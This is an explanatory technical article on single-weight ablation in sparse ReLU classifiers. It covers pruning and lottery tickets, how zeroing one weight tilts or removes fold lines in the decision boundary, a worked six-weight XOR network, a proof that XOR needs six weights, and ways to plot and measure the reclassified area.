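# Single-weight ablation in very sparse neural networks: what removing one connection shows about the decision boundary

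## Weights, pruning and decision boundaries

In single-weight ablation, an experimenter sets one weight, a number inside a trained neural network, to zero, leaves the others unchanged, and compares the network's behavior before and after. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, a plot can show whether the decision boundary, the line between the classes, moves. The method has no standard name and is practical mainly in networks with very few working connections. Many such networks come from pruning, which deletes most of a larger network's connections after training.

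### A classifier with two weights

The simplest classifier one can draw on paper takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and turns them into one number, the score:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The multipliers w₁ and w₂ are weights, and each belongs to one connection from an input to the unit that computes the sum. The constant b is that unit's bias. Training adjusts all three in small steps until the classifier makes few mistakes on labelled examples. A positive score puts an input in one class and a negative score puts it in the other. The decision boundary, where the class switches, is the set of inputs with a score of zero.

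Suppose w₁ = 2, w₂ = 3 and b = −6. The boundary is the line 2x₁ + 3x₂ = 6, which crosses the horizontal axis at 3 and the vertical axis at 2. The point (2, 2) has a score of 4 and falls in the positive class, while (1, 1) has a score of −1 and falls in the negative class. The margin at a point is the absolute value of its score. A change to the network flips the class of (1, 1) only if it raises the score there by more than 1, and flips the class of (2, 2) only if it lowers the score there by more than 4. Multiplying w₁, w₂ and b by ten would leave the line where it is but make every margin ten times larger, so margins are comparable only within one network.

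The ratio of the two weights sets the tilt of the line. Changing the bias alone slides the line without turning it. Biases do not count as weights here, so single-weight ablation leaves them in place.

A single unit of this kind can only draw a straight line. A bent boundary needs hidden units, which sit between the inputs and the output. Each hidden unit computes its own weighted sum, adds its own bias, and passes the result through a non-linear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A small network with two hidden units might compute the score

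g(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1

Where both inputs are positive, the boundary is the slanted line x₁ + x₂ = 1. Where x₂ is negative, the second hidden unit outputs zero and the boundary runs vertically at x₁ = 1. Where x₁ is negative, it runs horizontally at x₂ = 1. ReLU networks generally draw their boundaries this way, out of straight pieces that meet where some hidden unit switches on or off. (With more than two classes, a network computes one score per class and picks the highest, and the boundary lies where the top two scores tie.)

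This network has six possible weights, four from the inputs to the hidden units and two from the hidden units to the output. Two of the six are zero, because the first hidden unit does not use x₂ and the second does not use x₁. In a sparse network, most of the possible weights are zero.

### How pruning makes a network sparse

Ordinary training leaves almost no weight at exactly zero. The usual way to get zeros is magnitude pruning, which goes in rounds:

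1. Train the full network.
2. Rank the weights by absolute size, set the smallest to zero (often the smallest fifth) and hold them there.
3. Choose starting values for the surviving weights: either keep the values they have, or rewind them to values from earlier in training.
4. Train the survivors again.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the network is sparse enough or its accuracy falls too far.

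Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, kept the trained weights of the connections that remained after pruning. They cut AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million parameters to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy. Much of this reduction depended on retraining. Without it, accuracy began to drop once about a third of the connections remained, compared with about a tenth when the network was retrained. One aggressive cut could shrink AlexNet fivefold before accuracy dropped, and several rounds of cutting and retraining increased that to ninefold.

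Ranking weights by size is a rule of thumb, because a small weight can matter more than a large one if its input is large enough. Suppose x₁ in the two-input classifier is a length, and someone records it in centimetres instead of metres. To draw the same boundary, the classifier now needs a w₁ a hundred times smaller, and a pruning program could well delete it.

Rewinding, the other option at step 3, became prominent with *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018). The hypothesis holds that a large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match the full network's test accuracy when trained alone from those same starting weights, in no more training steps. Frankle and Carbin called such subnetworks winning tickets because their connections happened to draw starting values that suit training.

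The basic test in "The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" used a network of 266,000 weights trained to classify handwritten digits. Each round of pruning removed 20 per cent of the remaining weights in most layers and reset the rest to their original random values. A subnetwork with 3.6 per cent of the weights still performed as well as the full network. When the same connections were given new random starting values, accuracy began to fall with 21 per cent of the weights left. The experiments covered only small image tasks, and finding one of these subnetworks, or "winning tickets", meant training a network 15 or more times.

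The claim in its original form did not hold for larger networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) pruned ResNet-50, a much larger image classifier, and reset the remaining weights to their starting values. The resulting subnetwork was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the full network and barely more accurate than a subnetwork with randomly chosen connections. When they instead reset the weights to their values from early in training, the subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy.

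Someone who only wants a sparse network to study may not need to rewind the weights. In *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020) tried a variant that keeps the trained values of the remaining weights but repeats the earlier schedule of step sizes. It matched or beat weight rewinding in every setting they tested, and both beat the older practice of retraining with small, fixed steps. The main complaint about pruning in rounds is still the amount of training it requires. According to Tscheschner, Veas and Masana (2026), in *One Loop, Two Gains*, the repeated training has largely confined the procedure to use as an analysis tool.

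These networks are still far too big to examine weight by weight. A ticket with 3.6 per cent of 266,000 weights has about 9,600 of them. Pruning 20 per cent of the remaining weights each round would take 43 rounds to get from 266,000 to fewer than 20, and there is no reason to expect the network to still read digits by then. Networks with a handful of weights are feasible when the task has only two or three inputs and the network was small to begin with.

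### Pruning and ablation

Pruning and single-weight ablation both set a weight to zero. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla), an early paper on pruning, defines deleting a parameter as setting it to zero and freezing it there, which leaves a smaller network. In an ablation, the experimenter records what changed and then restores the weight before testing the next one. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the two by purpose. It removes parts of a network to learn how the network organises what it has learned, whereas pruning aims to make the network smaller and faster.

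The absence of retraining matters as much as the purpose, because the damage mostly disappears once the remaining weights can adjust. Meyes and colleagues removed up to 80 per cent of the filters in one layer of VGG-19, another image classifier, and one episode of retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, show a similar recovery in a small network that evaluates logical formulae. Keeping only the largest quarter of one layer's trained weights reduced accuracy from 0.978 to 0.725. Rewinding that quarter to its starting values and training it again raised accuracy to 0.963, though the retrained network often relied on different hidden units. The fall to 0.725 is the evidence about what the missing weights were doing, since the later 0.963 reflects what the rest could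 learn to do without them.

*Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of "ablation" for technical systems to Newell, who proposed removing components of a complex system to see what each contributed. Machine-learning papers now also use the term more loosely. An "ablation study" usually means leaving a component out of the design, training the system without it, and reporting that the full version scores higher. Such a study compares two designs, whereas single-weight ablation removes one connection from a particular network that has already been trained.

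Hütten and colleagues argue that pruning and ablation have such different aims that comparing them is not meaningful. That seems too strong for very sparse networks, where researchers use ablation to examine the network that pruning produced. Some of the oldest pruning methods also rank weights by the estimated effect of ablating each one.

### Removing a weight and removing a unit

Most ablation experiments remove more than one weight at a time. Meyes and colleagues took a digit classifier with 20 units in its first hidden layer and switched off those units one at a time by zeroing all their incoming weights. Removing one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing another lowered it by only 1.4. But each unit had 784 incoming weights, one per pixel, and ten outgoing ones, so a large drop shows that the unit mattered to that network but not which of its connections did.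 The pruning literature makes the same distinction. Renda and colleagues call pruning unstructured when it removes individual weights and structured when it removes whole neurons or filters.

In the digit classifier, zeroing a unit's incoming weights was equivalent to deleting the unit only because Meyes and colleagues had trained the network without biases. If the first hidden unit of the small network above computed ReLU(x₁ + 0.5), zeroing its incoming weight would make it output 0.5 for every input, which would add a constant to the score regardless of x₁. Zeroing the outgoing weight instead would remove the unit's entire contribution to the score. In VGG-19, which does have biases, Meyes and colleagues zeroed those as well.

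In a very sparse network, removing one weight can have the same effect as removing a whole unit. Each hidden unit in the small network has one incoming and one outgoing weight, and with no bias in the unit, zeroing either weight removes its effect on the output. Han and colleagues' pruning method deletes a unit and its remaining connections once it has lost all its inputs or all its outputs. Deleting a unit with no outputs does not change the network's output. A unit with no inputs but a positive bias still produces a constant output, so before deleting it, one would have to multiply that constant by each outgoing weight and add the result to the bias of the unit that weight feeds.

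### Why sparsity invites the method

Ablating a weight that is already zero changes nothing, so the number of experiments equals the number of weights that remain. With 20 weights there are 20 ablations, and a person can look at a picture of every one. If single removals leave something unexplained, there are 190 pairs to test, and a computer can test all of the million or so possible combinations. With a billion weights, testing each one for a second would take nearly 32 years, and nobody could look at all the results. Researchers who work on larger networks sample instead. Hütten and colleagues zeroed random portions of a component's weights, from 5 to 50 per cent, in networks that locate objects in photographs, and averaged the results over 100 random draws at each level. This measures how much the network depends on the component, but not what each weight does.

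Dense networks are also hard to interpret because many small weights contribute to each neuron. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) generally looked at the largest weights into a neuron, since there were too many small ones to inspect them all. They did not know how much of a neuron's behavior the small weights explained. They hoped sparse networks might help by eliminating these weights, but called it speculative whether conclusions from a sparse network would hold for an ordinary one. That hope has since led researchers to train language models in which most weights are zero.

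### Two older reasons to zero a weight

Engineers were setting weights to zero well before anyone did it to explain a classifier. To decide which parameters to prune, Le Cun and colleagues defined a parameter's saliency as the change in the network's error when that parameter alone is set to zero, which is what a single-weight ablation measures. Their network had about 2,600 parameters, and they judged that temporarily deleting each one and measuring the error again would be "prohibitively laborious", though a present-day laptop could do it in minutes. They instead used the curvature of the error around the trained values, estimating the change as half the second derivative of the error with respect to the parameter, times the parameter squared. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) extended the estimate to use all the second derivatives, including those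 that link one weight to another.

Other researchers studied how networks respond to faults. People often described neural networks as naturally fault-tolerant, and Carter, Rudolph and Nucci tested this idea on CMAC networks in *Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks* by introducing faults into the weights after training. One of these faults, "loss of weight", in effect removed a connection. Segee and Carter (1991), in *Fault Tolerance of Pruned Multilayer Networks*, studied pruning and fault tolerance together by zeroing each weight in turn in both pruned and unpruned networks.

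## How removing one weight moves the boundary

A pencil is enough to work out what removing a weight does to a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Take a network with two inputs and look at a single hidden unit

h(x) = ReLU(px₁ + qx₂ + c)

with input weights p and q and bias c. The unit has one output weight, v, so it adds v·h(x) to the score. The other hidden units add their own terms in the same way, and the output's bias completes the sum. A single-weight ablation sets p, q or v to zero.

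### Fold lines

The unit outputs zero on one side of the line px₁ + qx₂ + c = 0. On the other, its active side, the output grows in proportion to the distance from the line. If the score is the height of a sheet of paper above the input plane, each hidden unit creases the sheet along its own line, which is therefore called a "fold line". Crossing to the active side adds vp to the sheet's slope in the x₁ direction and vq to its slope in the x₂ direction. The sheet is flat between fold lines, so the decision boundary consists of straight pieces.

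Knauth (2020) proved in *The Self-Simplifying Machine* that a network with one hidden layer of N units has at most N fold lines, and that their positions don't depend on the input. The linear formula for an input's score depends only on which side of each line the input lies on.

Knauth also states that the pieces of boundary on the two sides of a fold line always meet on that line. The unit outputs zero there, so the formulas for both sides give the same score. But the proof shows only that if the two pieces cross when extended, they cross on the fold line. They can also be parallel and never cross, as in the XOR network below.

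### Removing an output weight

Setting a unit's outgoing weight v to zero subtracts v·h(x) from the score, where h(x) is the unit's output. On the unit's inactive side, h(x) is zero, so neither the score nor the boundary changes. On the active side, the change in score grows with distance from the fold line. The point where the boundary crosses the fold line does not move, and the new boundary passes straight through it unless another unit also folds the score there.

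The earlier example g(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1 shows this. Its second unit folds the score along the horizontal axis, where x₂ = 0, so the boundary bends where it crosses that axis, at (1, 0). Removing the second unit's output weight leaves the score ReLU(x₁) − 1, whose boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 1. Below the axis, this is the same as the original boundary. Above the axis, it replaces the original's slanted and horizontal pieces.

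This one-sidedness comes from the ReLU. An interactive page from Dartmouth shows the same kind of line for units that use tanh, a smooth function whose output runs from −1 far to one side of the line to +1 far to the other. Removing a tanh unit's output weight changes the score on both sides of its line.

Knauth compared the directions of the boundary on the two sides of a fold line and found that the angle between them approaches zero as v does. Knauth's pruning method therefore deletes the hidden unit with the smallest output weight, refits the output layer, and repeats. Deleting a unit also removes its fold line, so the regions on either side of the line merge in pairs. After refitting, the formula for a merged region is close to an average of the two formulas it replaces.

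Knauth tried this on home-loan records with 55 predictors per loan. A network with 201 hidden units predicted defaults with 76.6 per cent accuracy, and a version with only two reached 75.9 per cent. A version with one unit was less accurate. Its score depends only on that unit's output, which is constant along any line parallel to the fold line, so the boundary must be parallel to the fold line too. Knauth preferred deleting units one at a time, because a series of small bends in the same direction can add up to a broad curve, which can be lost if they are all deleted at once.

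These results come from pruning with refitting, so they do not show what removing each unit would have done without refitting. The output weight is also a poor measure of how deep a crease is, because the change of slope depends on vp and vq. Rolnick and Körding (2019) point out in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* that multiplying a unit's input weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. This rescaling can make v arbitrarily small without flattening the crease.

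### Removing an input weight

Setting p to zero turns the unit into ReLU(qx₂ + c). Its fold line becomes x₂ = −c/q, which is parallel to the x₁ axis. The old fold line and the new one cross the x₂ axis at the same point, so the line pivots about that point. (If q was already zero, no fold line remains, and the unit outputs the constant ReLU(c).)

Removing the weight has the same effect as setting x₁ to 0 for this one unit while the other units still receive the true value. The score therefore cannot change for any input where x₁ is already 0. For other inputs, it changes by at most |v·p·x₁|, because a ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does. An input with a larger margin than that keeps its classification, and checking this takes no experiment.

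The score changes by exactly −v·p·x₁ wherever the unit is active both before and after the ablation. Removing an input weight therefore tends to tilt the boundary, while removing an output weight eliminates a fold. Both effects appear in the XOR network below.

### When an input changes class

A change in score need not change any predictions. Write d(x) for the new score minus the old one. An input switches class when d(x) has the opposite sign to f(x) and is larger in absolute value than the margin. (If the two are exactly equal in size, the input lands on the new boundary.)

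Removing the second unit's output weight from g gives an example of each case:

- The point (0.5, 0.8) has a score of 0.3. The removal subtracts 0.8, giving −0.5, and the point switches class.
- The point (2, 0.5) has a score of 1.5. The removal subtracts 0.5, which is less than the margin, and the point stays in the positive class.
- The point (0.2, 0.3) has a score of −0.5. The removal subtracts 0.3 and pushes it further into the negative class.

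The sign of the output weight v determines which way inputs can switch. A hidden unit's output is never negative, so removing a positive v can only lower scores and shrink the positive region, while removing a negative v can only enlarge it. For input weights, the same rule applies to the sign of the product vp, as long as x₁ is never negative. If vp is positive, removing p can only lower scores. The effect reverses when x₁ is negative.

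### A six-weight network for XOR

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A classifier for it must put (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the positive class and (0, 0) and (1, 1) in the negative class. No straight line separates these pairs, so the task needs a hidden layer, at least with ordinary units. This network solves it:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

f = h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5

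The network is the standard textbook solution to XOR from *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), with 0.5 subtracted from the output. The textbook version outputs 0 or 1, so after the subtraction the sign of the output gives the class. Of the six weights, the four input weights all equal 1, and the two output weights are 1 and −2.

Both hidden units depend only on the sum x₁ + x₂, so the score does too. When the sum is below 0, both units output zero and the score is −0.5. Between 0 and 1, only h₁ is active, and the score rises with the sum, passing through zero at 0.5. Above 1, h₂ is also active and adds −2 to the slope of 1, so the score falls and passes through zero again at 1.5. The positive region is the diagonal strip where the sum lies between 0.5 and 1.5. All four data points have a margin of 0.5.

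The two edges of the strip are the parallel boundary pieces mentioned above. They lie on either side of h₂'s fold line, where the sum is 1, and do not touch it.

The strip also extends forever in both directions. The point (5, −4) is in the positive class because its coordinates add up to 1, although XOR is not defined for such a point. *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) trained a ReLU network with two hidden units on XOR and found the same kind of strip, which did not solve the task correctly beyond the range of the training data.

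Pruning can produce a network of this size. Frankle and Carbin tested their lottery ticket hypothesis on XOR. Of 1,000 networks trained with two hidden units, only 49.1 per cent learned a correct boundary, compared with 98.5 per cent of networks with ten. They then pruned ten-unit networks down to two units in steps, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained again. In 91.5 per cent of trials, this gave a two-unit network with a correct boundary. Two units are therefore enough to represent XOR, but training is much more likely to find a correct boundary when it starts with more.

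### The six ablations

The table lists the result of removing each weight in turn. The scores are for the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), in that order.

| Weight removed | Scores at the four points | Positive region | Function on the four points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | x₁ + x₂ between 0.5 and 1.5 | XOR |
| x₁ → h₁ | −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1.5 | x₂ > 0.5 and 2x₁ + x₂ < 1.5 | x₂ and not x₁ |
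| x₂ → h₁ | −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | x₁ > 0.5 and x₁ + 2x₂ < 1.5 | x₁ and not x₂ |
| x₁ → h₂ | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | x₁ + x₂ > 0.5 and x₂ − x₁ < 1.5 | OR |
| x₂ → h₂ | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | x₁ + x₂ > 0.5 and x₁ − x₂ < 1.5 | OR |
| h₂ → output | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | x₁ + x₂ > 0.5 | OR |
| h₁ → output | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −2.5 | None | Always negative |

Removing the weight from x₁ to h₁ changes h₁ to ReLU(x₂) and the score to ReLU(x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.5. Where x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, the second term is zero and the score is positive when x₂ is above 0.5. Where x₁ + x₂ is more than 1 and x₂ is positive, the score simplifies to 1.5 − 2x₁ − x₂, which is positive when 2x₁ + x₂ is below 1.5. Where x₂ is zero or negative, the score is negative for every x₁. The region with a positive score is therefore a wedge with its corner at (0.5, 0.5).

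Removing the weight turns the old strip into the wedge by rotating the strip's two edges. Inputs with x₁ = 0 keep their scores, so each edge pivots about the point where it crosses the x₂ axis. The lower edge pivots about (0, 0.5) until it is horizontal, and the upper edge pivots about (0, 1.5) and becomes steeper. The edges, which were parallel, now meet on h₂'s fold line.

Of the four data points, only (1, 0) changes class. Its score drops by 1, from 0.5 to −0.5. The score at (1, 1) also drops by 1, but that point was already in the negative class, so its margin only increases. Removing the weight from x₂ to h₁ has the same effect with the inputs swapped, so (0, 1) changes class instead.

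Outside the square, where x₁ can be negative, removing x₁ → h₁ can move inputs the other way. For example, it raises the score of the point (−1, 1) from −0.5 to 0.5.

Removing the weight from x₁ to h₂ leaves h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 1). Where x₂ is at most 1, h₂ is zero and the score is positive when x₁ + x₂ is above 0.5. Where x₂ is above 1, the score is positive when x₁ − x₂ + 1.5 is above 0. The lower edge of the strip stays in place but now ends at (−0.5, 1). The upper edge rotates 90° about (0, 1.5) and now slopes up to the right instead of down. The two edges meet at a right angle, and the region between them contains (1, 1), so the network now computes OR. Removing the weight from x₂ to h₂ instead gives the mirror image, with its corner at (1, −0.5).

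Removing the output weight of h₂ leaves the score ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 0.5. The upper edge of the strip disappears, so everything above the lower edge is positive and the network again computes OR.

Inside the unit square, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the three OR networks have the same boundary and identical scores, because h₂ contributes nothing and the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 in each. Inputs outside the square can distinguish them. At (2, 0), the network without x₂ → h₂ has a score of −0.5 and the other two have a score of 1.5. At (0, 2), the network without x₁ → h₂ has the negative score. A reader who sees only a plot of the square could therefore conclude that these three weights do the same thing, although this is true only on the data.

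The last ablation removes the output weight of h₁, which leaves an output of −2h₂ − 0.5. This is never above −0.5, so the network classifies every input as negative and has no boundary. It misclassifies both (1, 0) and (0, 1), whereas each of the other five ablations causes one error. Holding h₁ at its average value instead of zero would preserve a boundary.

The results also depend on how the inputs represent true and false. In the benchmark description *XOR*, Scott Fahlman lets researchers use −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1. The network can compute the same function with this coding if its weights and biases are adjusted. But removing an input weight has the same effect on the hidden unit as setting that input to 0, which is now halfway between true and false instead of false. Removing x₁ → h₂ from the recoded network is therefore equivalent to replacing h₂ with ReLU(x₂ − 0.5) in the original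 one. The scores at the four points become −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, so the predicted class follows x₁ alone, with two errors instead of one.

### Large weights and large effects

The largest weight in the XOR network is the −2 from h₂ to the output. Removing it causes one error, while removing the output weight of h₁, which is half the size, causes two. The ranking by size is also partly arbitrary. Doubling h₂'s input weights and bias and halving its output weight, a rescaling that Rolnick and Körding describe, gives the same function. The two input weights of h₂ are then the largest in the network, and h₂'s output weight is −1. Magnitude pruning would now rank the weights differently, but all six ablations would give the same results, because a weight set to zero stays zero when rescaled.

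Frankle and Carbin's XOR experiment suggests that this matters in practice. They compared three ways of choosing which hidden units to prune:

| Units pruned first | Trials ending with a correct two-unit network |
|---|---|
| Smallest output weight | 78.6% |
| Smallest average input weight | 83.8% |
| Smallest product of the output weight and the sum of the input weights | 91.5% |

All three rankings use absolute sizes. Frankle and Carbin suggest that the product did best because, with inputs of 0 and 1, it roughly tracks how active a unit is and so how much it influences the output. This is consistent with the geometry, since removing the unit changes the score by v·h(x), which depends on v and, through h, on the input weights. If the bias is zero, rescaling also leaves the product unchanged, but not the other two measures. The product is still only an approximation, because it ignores the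 signs of the weights and a unit with large weights can be inactive on the data.

### A different network for the same task

Frankle and Carbin give another XOR network with six weights. In its simplest form the score is

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − 0.5

which equals the absolute difference between the inputs, minus 0.5. Here the strip runs along the other diagonal and is the negative region. It contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the positive points lie on either side of it. The scores at the four data points are the same as before.

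The first hidden unit is active only when x₁ is larger than x₂, so it produces the positive output at (1, 0). The second unit produces the positive output at (0, 1). Removing the first unit's output weight or its positive input weight moves (1, 0) to the negative class, and the network then computes "x₂ and not x₁". The corresponding removals in the second unit leave "x₁ and not x₂". Removing either negative input weight gives OR. Each of the six ablations causes exactly one error, and none removes the whole boundary.

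In the textbook network, removing the output weight of h₁ causes more errors than removing any of the other five weights. In Frankle and Carbin's network, removing any one of the six causes the same number of errors. The task and the number of weights are the same, so the difference comes from how each network arranges the computation. Testing only the textbook network therefore wouldn't show whether XOR itself depends on one connection more than the others. Training could produce either arrangement or a less regular one. The *Deep Feedforward Networks* chapter notes that XOR has other equivalent solutions, that the starting values determine which one training finds, and that training would not usually find whole-number weights like these.

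### Why XOR needs six weights

Removing any one weight from either network breaks XOR, because a ReLU network with one hidden layer needs at least six non-zero weights to compute XOR when its inputs connect to the output only through hidden units. This minimum holds for any number of hidden units and any bias values.

The proof starts from an observation in the *Deep Feedforward Networks* chapter. When x₁ is 0, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 must raise the score, because (0, 0) is negative and (0, 1) is positive. When x₁ is 1, raising x₂ must lower the score. The chapter uses this to show that a linear model cannot compute XOR, since it multiplies x₂ by the same number whatever x₁ is. The argument extends to hidden units as follows:

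1. Ignore any hidden unit with an output weight of zero, since it cannot affect the score.
2. Suppose that only one of the remaining units has a non-zero weight from x₂. Raising x₂ can then change the score only through this unit.
3. A ReLU never falls when its input rises. So if the unit's weight from x₂ is positive, raising x₂ raises its output or leaves it unchanged, whatever the value of x₁. If the weight is negative, raising x₂ lowers the output or leaves it unchanged.
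4. Multiplying by the output weight may reverse the direction, but it reverses it for both values of x₁. The score therefore cannot rise when x₁ is 0 and fall when x₁ is 1.
5. So x₂ must reach at least two hidden units. By the same argument, so must x₁. That takes at least four input weights.
6. Each of the units involved needs an output weight, and there are at least two of them. The total is at least six.

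A network with exactly six weights must therefore have two hidden units that both receive both inputs.

The proof is stronger evidence than the ablations, which show only that the network fails when one weight is missing and the others keep their values. The proof shows that the network would still fail whatever values the remaining five weights and all the biases took, so retraining could get at most three of the four points right. Five of the six ablated textbook networks already get three right, and the sixth could too, because h₂ alone can compute OR with suitable weights and biases.

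The proof requires only that the ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, so it also holds for step functions, which jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold, and for the older sigmoid units, which make the same change smoothly. Bland (1998) reached a matching result for step units in *Learning XOR* by listing every case. A step unit with two binary inputs can compute 14 of the 16 possible true-or-false functions, all except XOR and its opposite. Two hidden units and an output unit can therefore form 14 × 14 × 14 = 2,744 combinations. Only 16 of them compute XOR, and in all 16 every unit depends on both of its inputs, so all six weights are non-zero.

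Other designs avoid the limit. *Logical Activation Functions* describes units that compute a continuous version of XNOR, the opposite of XOR, and these can solve the task with no hidden layer. Direct connections from the inputs to the output, often called skip connections, also help. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers, in *Classification of all Stationary Points on a Neural Network Error Surface*, call a network with one hidden unit and two such connections the simplest that can represent XOR. It has five weights, not counting biases. A ReLU version is

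x₁ + x₂ − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.5

The five-weight network with direct connections from the inputs to the output has exactly the same boundary as the six-weight network. The direct connections replace h₁, which on the data only passes on the sum of the inputs. This design needs at least five weights, because each input needs two routes to the output and at least one hidden unit needs an output weight. Whether XOR needs a sixth weight therefore depends on which connections the designer allowed.

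### What depth adds

With more than one hidden layer, not all fold lines are straight. A unit in the second layer receives the outputs of the first layer, which change slope at the first layer's fold lines. Rolnick and Körding proved that, apart from exceptional choices of weights, a later unit's fold line bends exactly where it crosses the fold line of a unit in an earlier layer. The size of the bend reveals the weight between the two units if their layers are adjacent. Setting that weight to zero straightens the later unit's fold line where the two lines cross.

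Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, give a two-input example in which three first-layer units divide the plane into seven regions with three straight lines. One second-layer unit adds a fold line that closes into a ring of six segments, cutting six of the seven regions in two. The paper also shows that erasing the fold line of a unit in the last hidden layer leaves a pattern that another ReLU network could produce. Erasing an early unit's line while keeping the others in place may leave a pattern that no ReLU network could produce, because the later lines have bends that depend on the erased line. Actually ablating an early unit therefore also moves the later fold lines.

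The XOR network can serve as the first layer of a small example. Keep h₁ and h₂ as they were, and add a second hidden layer that applies the same trick again at half the scale:

k₁ = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂)

k₂ = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5)

f = k₁ − 2k₂ − 0.25

This network has ten weights. Its positive region consists of two parallel strips, one where x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.25 and 0.75 and one where it lies between 1.25 and 1.75, so the boundary has four lines. Removing the weight from x₁ to h₁ turns all four lines inside the unit square. The lower two become horizontal, at x₂ = 0.25 and x₂ = 0.75, and the upper two become steeper, at 2x₁ + x₂ = 1.25 and 2x₁ + x₂ = 1.75. The same ablation in the six-weight network turned only two lines. A third hidden layer built the same way would give eight lines, and removing the same weight would turn all of them.

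## Drawing and measuring the change

Unlike the XOR examples, a trained network has weights like 0.8173 and −2.406, so it is easier to let a computer draw the boundaries and measure how far they moved.

### One panel per weight

For a network with two inputs, choose a rectangular window of the input plane and lay a grid over it, say 400 points by 400. Compute the intact network's score at every grid point, then remove each weight in turn and compute the scores again on the same grid:

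```
F = scores of the intact network on the grid
for each non-zero weight w:
    saved = w
    w = 0
    G = scores of the ablated network on the grid
    w = saved
    draw the line G = 0, with the old line F = 0 dashed
    shade the points where F and G have opposite signs
    colour every point by G - F
    count the grid points and data points that switched class
```

Without the line that restores the weight, each panel would show the effect of all the removals so far. For the six-weight XOR network, the first pass and the loop together require about 1.1 million evaluations, which take about a second on a laptop.

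The map of the score change often has a simpler pattern than the boundary. On the unit square, removing x₁ → h₁ changes the score by −x₁, so the map shows vertical bands that deepen from left to right. Removing h₂ → output changes nothing below the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 1, and above it the change grows to +2 at the corner (1, 1). This removal changes the score on half of the square but changes the class on only an eighth of it.

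A grid misses anything narrower than its spacing. For ReLU networks, a program can avoid this by computing the endpoints of each straight piece of the boundary. *SyReNN* (2021) describes a tool that does this for two-dimensional input regions. Its example is an aircraft collision-avoidance network that picks one of five instructions from the position of an approaching plane. Another tool, which only bounds the network's outputs over small patches, needed 100 × 100 patches to produce a usable but still imprecise picture.

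The linear formula for each region equals zero along an entire line, and Knauth notes that this line may not pass through the region at all. To draw the boundary exactly, the program has to keep only the part of the line inside the region. Otherwise, the plot will contain boundaries that do not exist.

TensorFlow Playground, a web page that trains small two-input networks, draws similar pictures. It shows every unit's output as a heat map over a square centred on the origin, as Smilkov, Carter and colleagues (2017) explain in *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks*. In a network with more units than it needed, they saw first-layer units that had almost learned to classify the data by themselves, and many other units with little effect on the result. The heat maps are enough to show that a unit almost classifies the data, but the direct way to test how much the result depends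 on a unit is to remove it.

### Area switched

The area switched is the share of the window where inputs change class. On a grid, it is the fraction of points that switch. The table gives this fraction for the XOR network in two windows, next to the accuracy on the four data points.

| Weight removed | Accuracy | Area switched, inputs from 0 to 1 | Area switched, inputs from −1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
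| x₁ → h₁ or x₂ → h₁ | 75% | 56.25% | 24.3% |
| x₁ → h₂ or x₂ → h₂ | 75% | 12.5% | 38.9% |
| h₂ → output | 75% | 12.5% | 34.7% |
| h₁ → output | 50% | 75% | 30.6% |

The first three rows have the same accuracy, but removing x₁ → h₁ reclassifies more than four times as much of the unit square as removing h₂ → output. Removing x₁ → h₁ shrinks the positive region from 0.75 of the square to a wedge of 0.1875. Removing h₂ → output changes the class of only the triangle above x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, which has an area of 0.5 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.125.

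More data points would make accuracy a finer measure, but an ablation that corrects one prediction and makes another wrong would still leave accuracy unchanged. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (Sarwate, 2023) illustrates the problem with two models that have the same test accuracy but different boundaries. Disagreement between models on individual test points is called "churn".

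Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, compared separately trained image classifiers by the average share of points on which two networks predict the same class. Subtracting this score from 1 gives the area switched. ResNet-18 networks with a test accuracy of about 95 per cent agreed on only 84 per cent of the points. More accurate networks did not always agree more. MLP-Mixer networks were more accurate than vision transformers (82 against 75 per cent) but agreed less with each other (67 against 75 per cent). The same score would work for comparing an intact network with its ablated copy.

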